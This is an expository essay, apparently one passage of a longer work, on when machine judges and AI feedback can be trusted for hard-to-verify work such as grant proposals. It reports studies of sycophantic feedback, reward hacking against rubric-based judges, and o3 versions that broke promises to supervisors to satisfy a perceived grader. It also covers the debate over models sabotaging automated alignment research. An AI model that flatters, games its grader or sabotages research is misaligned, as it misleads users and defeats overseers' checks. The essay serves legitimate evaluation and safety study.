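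The scores are consistent with this worry but don't confirm it. The best models are close to the maximum on DTBench but well below the estimated ceiling on LMCA, where they rate arguments. The two scales measure different things, so the gap doesn't show how much skill fails to carry over. A more informative test would compare models of similar general ability to see whether those that do better on DTBench's settled questions also rate arguments more as experts do. The strongest models can no longer add much to this test, because their DTBench scores are too close to the maximum to differ much.

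## Feedback that seems useful and feedback that is useful

Few authors will plant flaws in their own drafts to test a machine reviewer. Most read its feedback, find that it makes sense, and conclude that the reviewer is good. DiGiovanni's *“Messy” tasks vs. hard-to-verify tasks* gives a reason to distrust that conclusion. Spelled out, his argument about the feedback on his own writing has three premises:

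1. It is easy to observe whether a reader reacts well to a piece of advice.
2. A model can learn to give advice that earns good reactions without learning to give advice that makes a text serve its purpose.
3. Readers' reactions are only loosely related to whether the advice serves that purpose.

Advice that impresses its reader is weak evidence that a model is good at improving texts. DiGiovanni uses "reaction" to mean whatever makes someone consider advice useful when they read it or soon afterwards, which includes much more than feeling flattered.

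The more often bad advice impresses people, the weaker the evidence is. Suppose the author of the fractions proposal thinks a model is equally likely to be a good or a bad adviser. If good advisers impress her 80% of the time and bad ones 60%, being impressed should raise her confidence that it is a good adviser only from 50% to 57%. If bad advisers impress her only 20% of the time, her confidence should rise to 80%.

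A developer who wants millions of reactions to machine feedback will mostly get first impressions. The reactions that matter most aren't easy to observe, because a careful author rereads the draft, tries the change and decides a week later whether it helped.

The objection to the premise about learning is that the easiest way to impress a careful reader may be to give good advice. Readers can check many of the reasons given for the advice, and they do seem to distinguish good advice from bad. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which students who didn't know the source of the comments on their academic writing rejected more than 40% of those from AI but less than 20% of those from their instructors. An author is less able to check the claim that a change will help the panel follow her argument, because she already knows what she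 means and can't easily notice what confuses other people.

People's reactions to advice are only loosely related to its results, even when the adviser is human. We still trust some human advisers because we usually know more about them than how their advice sounds. A colleague may have won grants or sat on panels, and nobody has trained her on the reactions of thousands of authors. Some human advisers do depend on their clients' satisfaction for their income, and the argument applies to them too. DiGiovanni notes that the correlation between reactions and results may even be negative in some contexts. The best advice may be unwelcome, such as a suggestion to delete the author's favourite paragraph.

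Expert readers can also be misled by how good something seems. Si and colleagues' reviewers rated AI research ideas above human ones, but the AI ideas lost that lead once other researchers had carried them out. A satisfaction survey, like the one at AAAI-26, can't measure how often this happens with feedback. Measuring that requires examining the work people produce after receiving it.

### Trials that measure the revised work

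*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) reports the largest such trial with peer reviewers, held at ICLR 2025. The researchers randomly selected about half of 44,831 reviews to be read by a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5, which suggested changes where a comment was vague, unprofessional, or mistaken about the paper. Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received suggestions, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The 26.6% excludes selected reviews that got no suggestions, mostly because the system found nothing to improve. Counting all of those as unchanged lowers the rate to 22.4%, still more than twice the control figure.

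Two AI researchers then compared 100 updated reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the updated version 89% of the time. This is better evidence than a satisfaction survey, but it isn't a randomised comparison. The sample contained only reviews whose writers had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, and nobody compared them with updated reviews from the control group. Reviewers who updated their reviews after receiving suggestions also added about 80 words on average, and Thakkar and colleagues cite evidence that length sways people who judge reviews.

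Reviews are meant to help authors improve their papers and to help the conference choose among them. In the randomised comparison, authors' replies were only 6% longer when the reviewer had been assigned to receive the system's help. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one such reviewer and 30.8% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Even a clear increase in acceptance wouldn't have shown that the conference chose better papers, and nobody measured whether the papers improved.

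The reviewers were well placed to filter the advice. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) notes that they had to have published at a leading conference or journal to be reviewers. They adopted only about 18% of the suggestions.

Trials with student writers come closer to testing whether feedback improves writing. In a trial by Lu and colleagues, 354 students in an introductory economics course each wrote two essays and revised both. For one essay, the teaching assistant saw comments suggested by a language model and could use, edit or drop them. For the other, the assistant wrote the feedback without AI. Average scores rose from 47% to 69% when the assistants had suggestions, and from 50% to 67% when they didn't. After adjustment for differences between students, assistants and first drafts, the advantage with AI suggestions was half a standard deviation,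 enough to move a student from the 50th to about the 70th percentile.

But the model scored the drafts with the same rubric and procedure that had produced the suggestions, so students who followed the suggestions were revising to meet the scoring criteria. An expert who marked 60 of the essays agreed with 84.6% of the model's judgements, which gives the scores some independent support. The assistants also wrote nearly twice as much when they had suggestions (286 words instead of 157), so some of the gain may have come from the amount of feedback.

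The essays were meant to teach economics, and a later test measured whether they had. Students who received AI suggestions averaged 59% and those who didn't averaged 56%, which is not a significant difference. The graders didn't know which feedback each student had received. The adjusted estimate is slightly negative, but it holds the quality of the final draft constant, so it excludes any learning that came from writing a better draft. That effect was probably small, since a draft that scored five points higher was associated with a test score less than half a point higher.

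*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) summarises earlier trials. In one with 459 German secondary pupils, feedback from GPT-3.5 Turbo improved their revisions, motivation and mood. In another, 150 Chinese university students wrote better with ChatGPT than with an older automated system or with neither. Lu and colleagues point out that the few earlier studies of student outcomes compared AI feedback with no feedback or with stock comments, which are easy to improve on. The German trial shows that feedback can both please pupils and help them, but it does not show that the feedback they prefer helps them more.

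To test that, researchers have to vary how pleasing the feedback is. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions. One called for objectivity, one for milder sycophancy (agreeing with users and flattering them), one for stronger sycophancy, and one left the model's usual manner unchanged. In their writing experiment, 198 people drafted two emails, got feedback from one version at least twice, and revised. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored the drafts from 0 to 5 without being told which version had given the feedback. Scores rose by an average of 0.30 points, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions.

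In a separate experiment, 200 other people discussed policy questions with the same versions. They gave the objective version an average satisfaction rating of 3.76 out of 5, and the unmodified model 4.41. Satisfaction therefore differed a lot between versions whose effects on writing were too similar to tell apart. This evidence is indirect, because the people who rated the versions weren't the ones who revised emails. The emails were also easy to write, and the results don't rule out differences of up to about 0.2 points from the unmodified model. Nobody revised without feedback, so a second look at the draft may explain some of the 0.30.

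Other trials have measured whether people act on advice. *When AI Whispered to Thousands of Papers* (Yanjiang, 2026) describes a trial covering more than 31,000 preprints, in which authors who received AI criticism were 12.55% more likely to upload a revision within a month. The researchers didn't measure whether the papers got better, and the control group received no message, so simply being contacted may have prompted some revisions. People can also act on advice without benefiting from it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o, 75% reported following its advice, but their well-being did not improve.

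### Feedback that changes with the user's opinion

Flattery is one way to earn good reactions without giving good advice. The SycophancyEval test measures flattery by asking a model to comment on an argument, a poem or a mathematical solution, and then to comment again after the user adds a sentence such as "I really like the argument". One of the arguments dismisses an environmentalist by falsely claiming that he expects renewable energy to end economic inequality, which is equally unfair whether or not the user likes the argument.

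Naveed and Fain ran this test on GPT-5.4-mini. The table shows how often the added sentence made the comments more positive, excluding ties. If the sentence had no effect, each figure would be about 50%.

| The user adds that they | Usual manner | Instructed to be objective |
|---|---|---|
| really like the work | 94.7% | 65.2% |
| wrote it | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| really dislike it | 2.2% | 7.1% |
| did not write it | 45.6% | 48.0% |

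The figures show the direction of the change but not its size, and they rely on GPT-4o's ratings of which comments were more positive. Some of the change may be reasonable, since a good teacher chooses gentler words for the person who wrote the argument and can do so without changing the verdict. But tact doesn't explain why comments almost always became less positive when the user merely disliked the work. The writer of the fractions proposal would do better not to tell the model what she thinks of her draft.

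Instructions to be objective helped a lot when the user liked the work, but hardly at all when the user disliked it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that prompts against sycophancy made feedback on the same three kinds of work less positive on average. That isn't necessarily an improvement, since a model that is harsh about everything would also score low on positivity.

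Training on readers' reactions may not discourage flattery, because readers often don't mark it down. Stanford (2026) summarises a study in *Science* in which people asked chatbots for advice about personal conflicts. Agreeable advice made them more convinced that they were right and less empathetic, but they still preferred it. This preference seems to have limits. In Naveed and Fain's discussions, the two sycophantic versions got no better ratings than the unmodified model, which was already quite agreeable. The objective version's low ratings may also have been due to its tone rather than its disagreement, because the instructions changed both.

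### When a judge's score becomes a training target

Developers often replace human reactions with a machine judge's scores, and training then exploits the judge's mistakes in the same way. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise,

where the bias covers whatever the judge overrates, such as length or confidence. A small bias may do little harm when a funder scores proposals whose authors never had the judge in mind. Training is different because it keeps favouring whatever raises the score. Suppose a model can improve an argument, which raises its true quality by 1 point. Or it can add confident padding, which lowers the quality by half a point but raises the bias by 2. The improvement earns 1 extra point and the padding earns 1.5, so training favours the padding.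 Noise does less harm, because no way of writing reliably increases it.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this while training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and science questions. A judge marked each answer against a rubric for that question, and the reward was the weighted share of rubric items that the judge credited. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers by the same rubrics, but their marks did not affect the training.

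Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the rubric items that the training judge had just begun to credit. The table shows the share of these items, by weight, that all three stronger models rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

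Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical items. The two measures have different denominators, but a developer who relied on the 10% would have badly underestimated how many of the apparent gains were false. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of that gain by step 450. A developer could not have told from the training judge's scores that it was time to stop.

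Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, but GPT-4o-mini made them about seven times as often. They credited answers that met only part of an item, left the required point unstated, or dealt with a related topic instead.

A better judge reduced the problem but didn't remove it. When GPT-OSS-120B was the judge during training on medical questions, the three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of questions with the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers for 78.4% without them. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

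The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer can mislead. The training judge applied most of the items correctly, but the model could satisfy them with longer and worse answers. Training on easily checked qualities can therefore make answers worse overall.

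Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once with each combination of judge and subject, and the verdicts without rubrics also came from language models, which may undervalue long answers. But that bias probably isn't the whole explanation, because the number of incorrect claims rose as the answers grew longer.

One of several remedies is to have a program do part of the checking. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model extracts a value from the answer, such as a time or a number, and a fixed program compares it with the correct one. A language model judges only the items that no program can check. After training on questions about images, average scores were 0.8 to 1.7 points higher with this method than with rewards for only a correct final answer. A funder could check the sample size in the fractions proposal this way, but the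 language model would still have to judge the weak argument.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) looks for cases where the training judge's score rises while a stronger judge's score falls. A constant bias in either judge can't produce that pattern, since it would shift all of that judge's scores equally. The paper's method leaves out a random subset of rubric items at each step, so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training.

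Training against a judge can also go well by some measures. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave judges a good reference answer to compare with. Across 11 models, the judges' average agreement with human verdicts rose from 73.7% to 79.1%. Two small models that trained on their own verdicts scored 5.3 and 3.6 points higher on two benchmarks with references than without them. However, language models judge both benchmarks, so some of the gain could come from biases that the judges share. The method also needs a reference answer, which a new research proposal doesn't have.

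### Models that side with their grader

A model can exploit a judge without knowing that the judge exists, because training reinforces whatever scored well. But a model might also learn to work out what its grader rewards and aim for that, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims for the grader's approval behaves exactly like one that follows the developers' wishes.

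To separate the two, the researchers gave copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They trained one on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and articles. In some of these the grader rewards finishing tasks at all costs, and in others OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. They trained the other on documents with the two preferences swapped. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete a programming task only by breaking the promise. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training.

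| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader would reward, even against the wishes of the company's leadership. It had broken promises about as often before seeing any documents as it did after seeing the ones about a grader that rewards finishing, so those documents didn't cause this. It almost stopped breaking promises when it believed that the grader rewards honesty.

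The researchers found a similar trend with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions favoured the grader more over users, leadership and the law, while the balance among those three changed much less. The researchers also tested a version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that had learned to cheat on programming tests. When they reversed its beliefs about which of two ways of building a list the grader preferred, its choices shifted towards the grader by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

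This evidence comes from one training run of one family of models, and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. None of the tasks involved giving feedback on someone's writing, so whether machine reviewers behave like this is an open question. If one did, testing it would be difficult, because it might criticise drafts candidly in a funder's test, where it expects candour to score well, but flatter authors who rate its feedback afterwards.

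## When machine evaluation can be relied on

Relying on a machine judge means acting differently because of its output, so the accuracy we need depends on the action. A judge that is too inaccurate for one job can be good enough for another. The person who wrote the fractions proposal can use a machine review to look for problems, and she loses little if half of the objections are wrong. A funder can use scores to rank a thousand proposals or to reject a single one, and a developer can use the same scores to train another model.

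| Use | What the judge has to get right | Errors that do little harm |
|---|---|---|
| Finding problems for an author to check | Most serious faults appear somewhere in the review | False alarms that are quick to dismiss |
| Ranking many items | Better items tend to get higher scores | Mistakes about single items |
| Deciding one case | The verdict on this item | Hardly any |
| Supplying a training signal | Scores still track quality after a model has learned to raise them | Random noise |

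### Five conditions

A machine judge can be relied on only if someone has measured its accuracy on items like the ones it will judge. Yang and colleagues found that moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to one about 19 times larger raised accuracy from 46% to 68% on one set of comparisons, but left it at about 77% on another. No model came first on all four of their datasets, so a funder can't choose a judge from a general ranking of models.

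The cost of each kind of error matters as much as how often the errors occur. If the author needs ten minutes to check an objection, and a correct one would save her a week of work, it is worth checking even if it has only a 1% chance of being right. A funder who rejects a proposal takes a different risk. Rejection makes sense only if

p × (cost of funding a poor proposal) > (1 − p) × (cost of rejecting a good one),

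where p is the probability that the proposal is poor. If rejecting a good proposal is four times as bad as funding a poor one, p has to be above 80%.

It also matters whether the recipient can check the output. The author can ask the schools where their specialist teachers work. An applicant who receives only a rejection can't check anything, so the same model may be reliable enough for the author's use but not for the funder's.

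Errors cancel out over many items only if they are independent. A judge that underrates plain prose will underrate the same applicants in every round and at every funder that uses the same model. Repeated votes from one model help little. By Yang and colleagues' figures, five votes from a MiniMax model are worth less than one and a half independent votes.

Finally, the scores have to stay accurate when people try to raise them. Once applicants know which model a funder uses, they can run it on their own drafts and revise until the score goes up.

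### Ranking a thousand proposals

Suppose that a funder receives 1,000 proposals and can pay for 100. Their quality follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and so do the judge's scores. If quality and scores have correlation r, the 100 proposals with the highest scores have an average quality of

r × 1.755,

because 1.755 is the average of the top tenth of a normal distribution. The uncertainty about one proposal, once we know its score, is √(1 − r²) of what it was before.

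| | r = 0.35 | r = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality of the 100 proposals with the highest scores | 0.61 | 1.23 |
| Reduction in uncertainty about a single proposal | 6% | 29% |
| How many of the 100 best proposals get funded | 24 | 47 |
| How many of the 100 best are lost if the funder rejects the lower-scoring half | 26 | 5 |
| Proposals that are at least 80% likely to be below average | 12 | 195 |

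A lottery would choose proposals with an average quality of 0 and fund about 10 of the best 100. The judge with a correlation of 0.35 does much better, so a funder with no other information should use it. But a typical proposal it chooses still has about a one-in-four chance of being below average. If wrongly rejecting a good proposal is four times as bad as funding a poor one, the funder could justify rejecting only 12 of the 1,000 based on the judge's assessment alone. A judge can therefore be useful for screening many proposals even if it is nearly useless for deciding on a single one.

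The figure of 0.35 is realistic because no machine judge in Bao and colleagues' survey of scientists did better. Noise in the scientists' ratings probably made the judges look somewhat worse than they were, though.

### Passing uncertain cases to people

A funder can improve on a mediocre judge by accepting only its confident verdicts. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, describe a way to do this that guarantees how often the accepted verdicts match people's:

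1. Collect human verdicts on a random sample of items. The main experiments used 500.
2. Have the judge give a verdict on each item and a level of confidence.
3. Start with a very high confidence threshold and lower it in small steps. At each step, count how often the judge disagrees with people on the items above the threshold, and calculate how high the true rate could plausibly be.
4. Stop before that upper limit exceeds the rate you are willing to accept.

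For example, if the judge disagreed with people on 10 of 100 confident items, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be as high as 15%, so the procedure uses 15%. Items below the threshold go to a stronger model with its own threshold, and people judge whatever remains.

In one experiment, GPT-4 matched people's choices between chatbot answers about 78% of the time. Jung and colleagues set a target of 85% agreement for the verdicts their procedure accepted. It accepted verdicts on 63% of the items and met the target in 91% of 1,000 runs, as designed. Accepting every verdict when GPT-4 was at least 85% confident met the target in only one run in a thousand, because the model was overconfident. To measure confidence better, Jung and colleagues prompted the model several times with examples of different people's preferences and averaged the results.

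The method saves work only if the judge's confidence helps predict whether it is right. In *SciPredict*, models predicted the results of scientific experiments correctly only about 20% of the time even when they were very confident. Human experts were right about 5% of the time when they thought a result couldn't be predicted without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time when they thought it could. With judges like those models, the method would find no acceptable threshold and would send nearly everything to people, which would be safe but save no work.

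The guarantee also holds only if new items resemble the sample, and it covers only average agreement. A judge that matches people on 85% of items overall could match them on 95% of the education trials but only 60% of the coastal surveys.

When people disagree, the guarantee means that the machine will usually match the majority, whether or not the majority is right. The cases the machine leaves to people are also harder to settle, because people disagree about them more. In the chatbot experiment, an average of 90% of people sided with the majority on items the machine judged, compared with 82% on items it left to people. The funder's referees will therefore receive the proposals they disagree about most, and each proposal may need more than one referee.

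### Combining a few human verdicts with many machine ones

Sometimes a funder needs only a total, such as the share of 10,000 proposals whose arguments are weak. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a small sample of human verdicts to correct the machine's average:

estimate = machine's average on the large set − average of (machine − human) on the small sample.

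Suppose that the machine calls 40% of the 10,000 arguments weak. A panel reads another 200 proposals, chosen at random from the same pool, and calls 60 of the arguments weak, while the machine calls 84 of them weak. The machine therefore overstates the share by 24 ÷ 200, or 12 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 28%. Its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of (machine − human) ÷ 200 + variance of machine verdicts ÷ 10,000).

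If the machine and the panel disagreed on 36 of the 200 proposals, the margin is 5.7 points. The panel's verdicts alone would give 30%, with a margin of 6.4 points. The machine's verdicts alone would give 40%, with a margin of 1 point, but that estimate is probably wrong. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) checked the method independently and found that the method's intervals contain the true value as often as they should, while intervals that treat predictions as the truth generally don't.

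The 10,000 machine verdicts helped disappointingly little here, narrowing the margin only as much as 46 more panel verdicts would have. This is partly due to a general limit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when a judge evaluates a model at least as accurate as itself, such corrections can at best halve the number of human labels needed. They found even smaller reductions in practice. Machine verdicts are therefore least helpful for evaluating the strongest models.

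The method requires that the 200 proposals come from the same population as the 10,000 and that nobody used the panel's verdicts to train or adjust the judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) contrasts it with corrections for measurement error, such as the Rogan–Gladen formula. These also correct only the total.

Both also treat the human label as the truth. Guerdan and colleagues point out that the problems with forced choices therefore carry over into the corrected estimate, so the 28% depends partly on how panel members choose when they are unsure. The funder can avoid some of this ambiguity by defining the total as, for example, the share of arguments for which at least half of referees would consider the label "weak" reasonable.

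### Testing whether a machine can replace a rater

A funder may also want to know whether a machine could take one referee's place. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items. It leaves out each person in turn and compares that person and the machine with the remaining people. For each item, it records whether the machine matches the others at least as well as the person does, and whether the person matches them at least as well as the machine does. The machine beats a person if

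machine's share > person's share − ε

by more than chance would explain, and it passes if it beats at least half of the people. The allowance ε reflects the machine's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts, so a machine with a share of 75% could beat an expert with a share of 85%. Experts do cost more to hire, but mistakes may also cost more on tasks that need experts, and a larger allowance makes the test easier to pass on exactly those tasks.

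The test requires the same people to rate many of the same items, which rarely happens in peer review. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *AltRA-Test*. For each item, they draw three human ratings, replace one with the machine's, and measure how much agreement across all the items changes. They repeat this with random resamples of the items. The machine passes if they can be confident that disagreement, measured as 1 minus a chance-corrected agreement score, rises by no more than a tenth. For example, if agreement among three people is 0.6, agreement among two people and the machine has to be above 0.56.

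With one standard prompt, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. Results varied widely by task, from every judge passing at identifying opinions in restaurant reviews to none passing at rating persuasiveness. Choosing the best prompt for each judge raised the number of passes to 95, but this gives each judge several attempts at the same test. On one dataset of photographs with known right answers, 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that matched or exceeded human accuracy passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

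A pass is weaker evidence when the judgement is contested. The test allows a larger rise in disagreement when people disagree more, and in simulations a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. A machine can also agree with the raters as a whole but not with some groups of them. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed overall, but only one passed within every demographic group.

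A machine that shares the raters' mistakes will pass both tests easily. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for judgements with a fixed list of options, a machine that always returns the majority verdict gets a perfect score on their measure. Passing the tests supports replacing one referee but not the whole panel, because three copies of the same model would make nearly the same mistakes.

### Delegating research that is hard to check

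These methods all need human verdicts good enough to measure a machine against. Researchers disagree about how much to rely on machines when human verdicts are doubtful, especially in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for using AI labour to make advanced AI safer. His next essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), explains that this is urgent because AI may soon speed up the development of more powerful AI, and safety research that depends on a few slow human researchers would fall behind.

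Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. The first aims to improve a number, such as a test score. The second, which he calls normal science, includes experiments and mathematics, and people have a good record of evaluating it. The third is conceptual research, such as philosophy and forecasts about the distant future. People evaluate it mostly by thinking about whether it is right, and their record is much worse. He proposes automating empirical alignment research first, because it is mostly normal science. Large numbers of automated researchers could then test ways of evaluating conceptual research, for instance by studying when a model that behaves well on checkable tasks also behaves well on uncheckable ones. People could supervise throughout.

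He is far from certain that this will work. AI assistance might not be enough to let ordinary crowd workers evaluate new work in string theory, for example, and models might deliberately sabotage the research or hold back their best work. He also thinks there may be too little time or data.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that automating alignment research could fail even if no model sabotages it. The research has to end in an overall assessment of how likely the next model is to be secretly pursuing its own aims. Nobody can safely test this by giving the model a chance to do serious harm, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge what the results imply. Bowkis and colleagues think people are systematically bad at such judgements, so models that learn from human approval will make mistakes that people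 tend to miss.

Combining evidence from several tests is also difficult, because the tests may not fail independently. Suppose that five tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. But if there is a 5% chance that the tests share a false assumption that makes them all fail, the chance that all five miss it is at least 5%. AI researchers that are copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions, and they may produce too much work for people to trace which results depend on which.

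Human research contains such errors too, as Bowkis and colleagues accept. Physicists believed for decades in an ether that carried light, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. A mistaken safety assessment might not be corrected in time, because developers could release a dangerous model before anyone found the mistake. A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research* on the forum LessWrong makes a similar objection to Carlsmith's comparison with other AI research, arguing that progress in making AI more capable eventually shows up in revenue and that developers can recover from failures in that work.

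The two sides agree on much, including that conceptual work is harder to evaluate. They disagree about whether success on the checkable part of the research can make evaluation of the rest good enough before a mistake becomes irreversible. Carlsmith thinks there is a real chance that it can, because experiments can show which methods of evaluation work. Bowkis and colleagues reply that experiments use substitutes for the real situation, and that deciding how much a substitute shows is itself one of the judgements that people make badly.

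Cooper and colleagues take the more direct approach of measuring how well models reason about conceptual questions and trying to improve that reasoning. The best model scored 73.6 on their index, well below their estimated ceiling of about 91, and even a higher score wouldn't rule out mistakes that their expert raters share.

One partial test would be to train a hidden fault into a model, have AI researchers write a safety assessment without knowing about the fault, and see whether they find it. Failure would count heavily against Carlsmith's plan, but success would be weaker evidence for it, because planted faults are often easier to find than natural ones.

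Bowkis and colleagues' argument is strongest against letting a machine's overall assessment decide whether to release a model. It is much weaker against using machines to look for mistakes in human-written assessments, since people can often confirm a mistake once someone points it out. Their argument also gives a reason to distrust purely human assessments, so excluding machines wouldn't make the work safe.

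### The five objections to the fractions proposal

The author can act on the objection about sample size once she has redone the calculation, regardless of how accurate the model is. A funder who wants to screen every proposal for this error would do better to have a program check the formula. If the program finds the error, the funder should ask for a correction instead of rejecting the proposal.

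She should check the schools' staffing records because of the objection about the control group. If specialist teachers do work mainly in the app schools, she should ask a trial specialist how to fix the design, since the model's remedy may be wrong. If the review hadn't mentioned the control group, that would have been only weak evidence that the design was sound.

A funder could use the model's prediction that the app will not beat the workbook to help rank many proposed trials, especially if the model has records of how similar trials turned out. But the prediction is a poor reason to reject this trial, because even if the model is right 70% of the time, the result is uncertain enough for a trial to be worthwhile.

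When a machine review calls an argument weak, its reasons are more useful than its verdict. If the reason given is that no school would change its teaching because of the result, the author can name one that would, then ask a colleague from outside the project whether the new version is convincing. A funder could use low scores to decide which proposals need another referee, after testing the machine judge against several referees on similar proposals. Rejecting a proposal on its score alone would require much better evidence of accuracy than anyone has for judgements of this kind.

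Nobody should rely on the model's ranking of the coastal erosion survey above the fractions trial until the funder names a purpose. If that purpose is public benefit per pound, the model can help estimate how many pupils the trial might affect and how many homes the survey might protect. The funder still has to decide how many pupils would need to improve at fractions to match the value of protecting one home.
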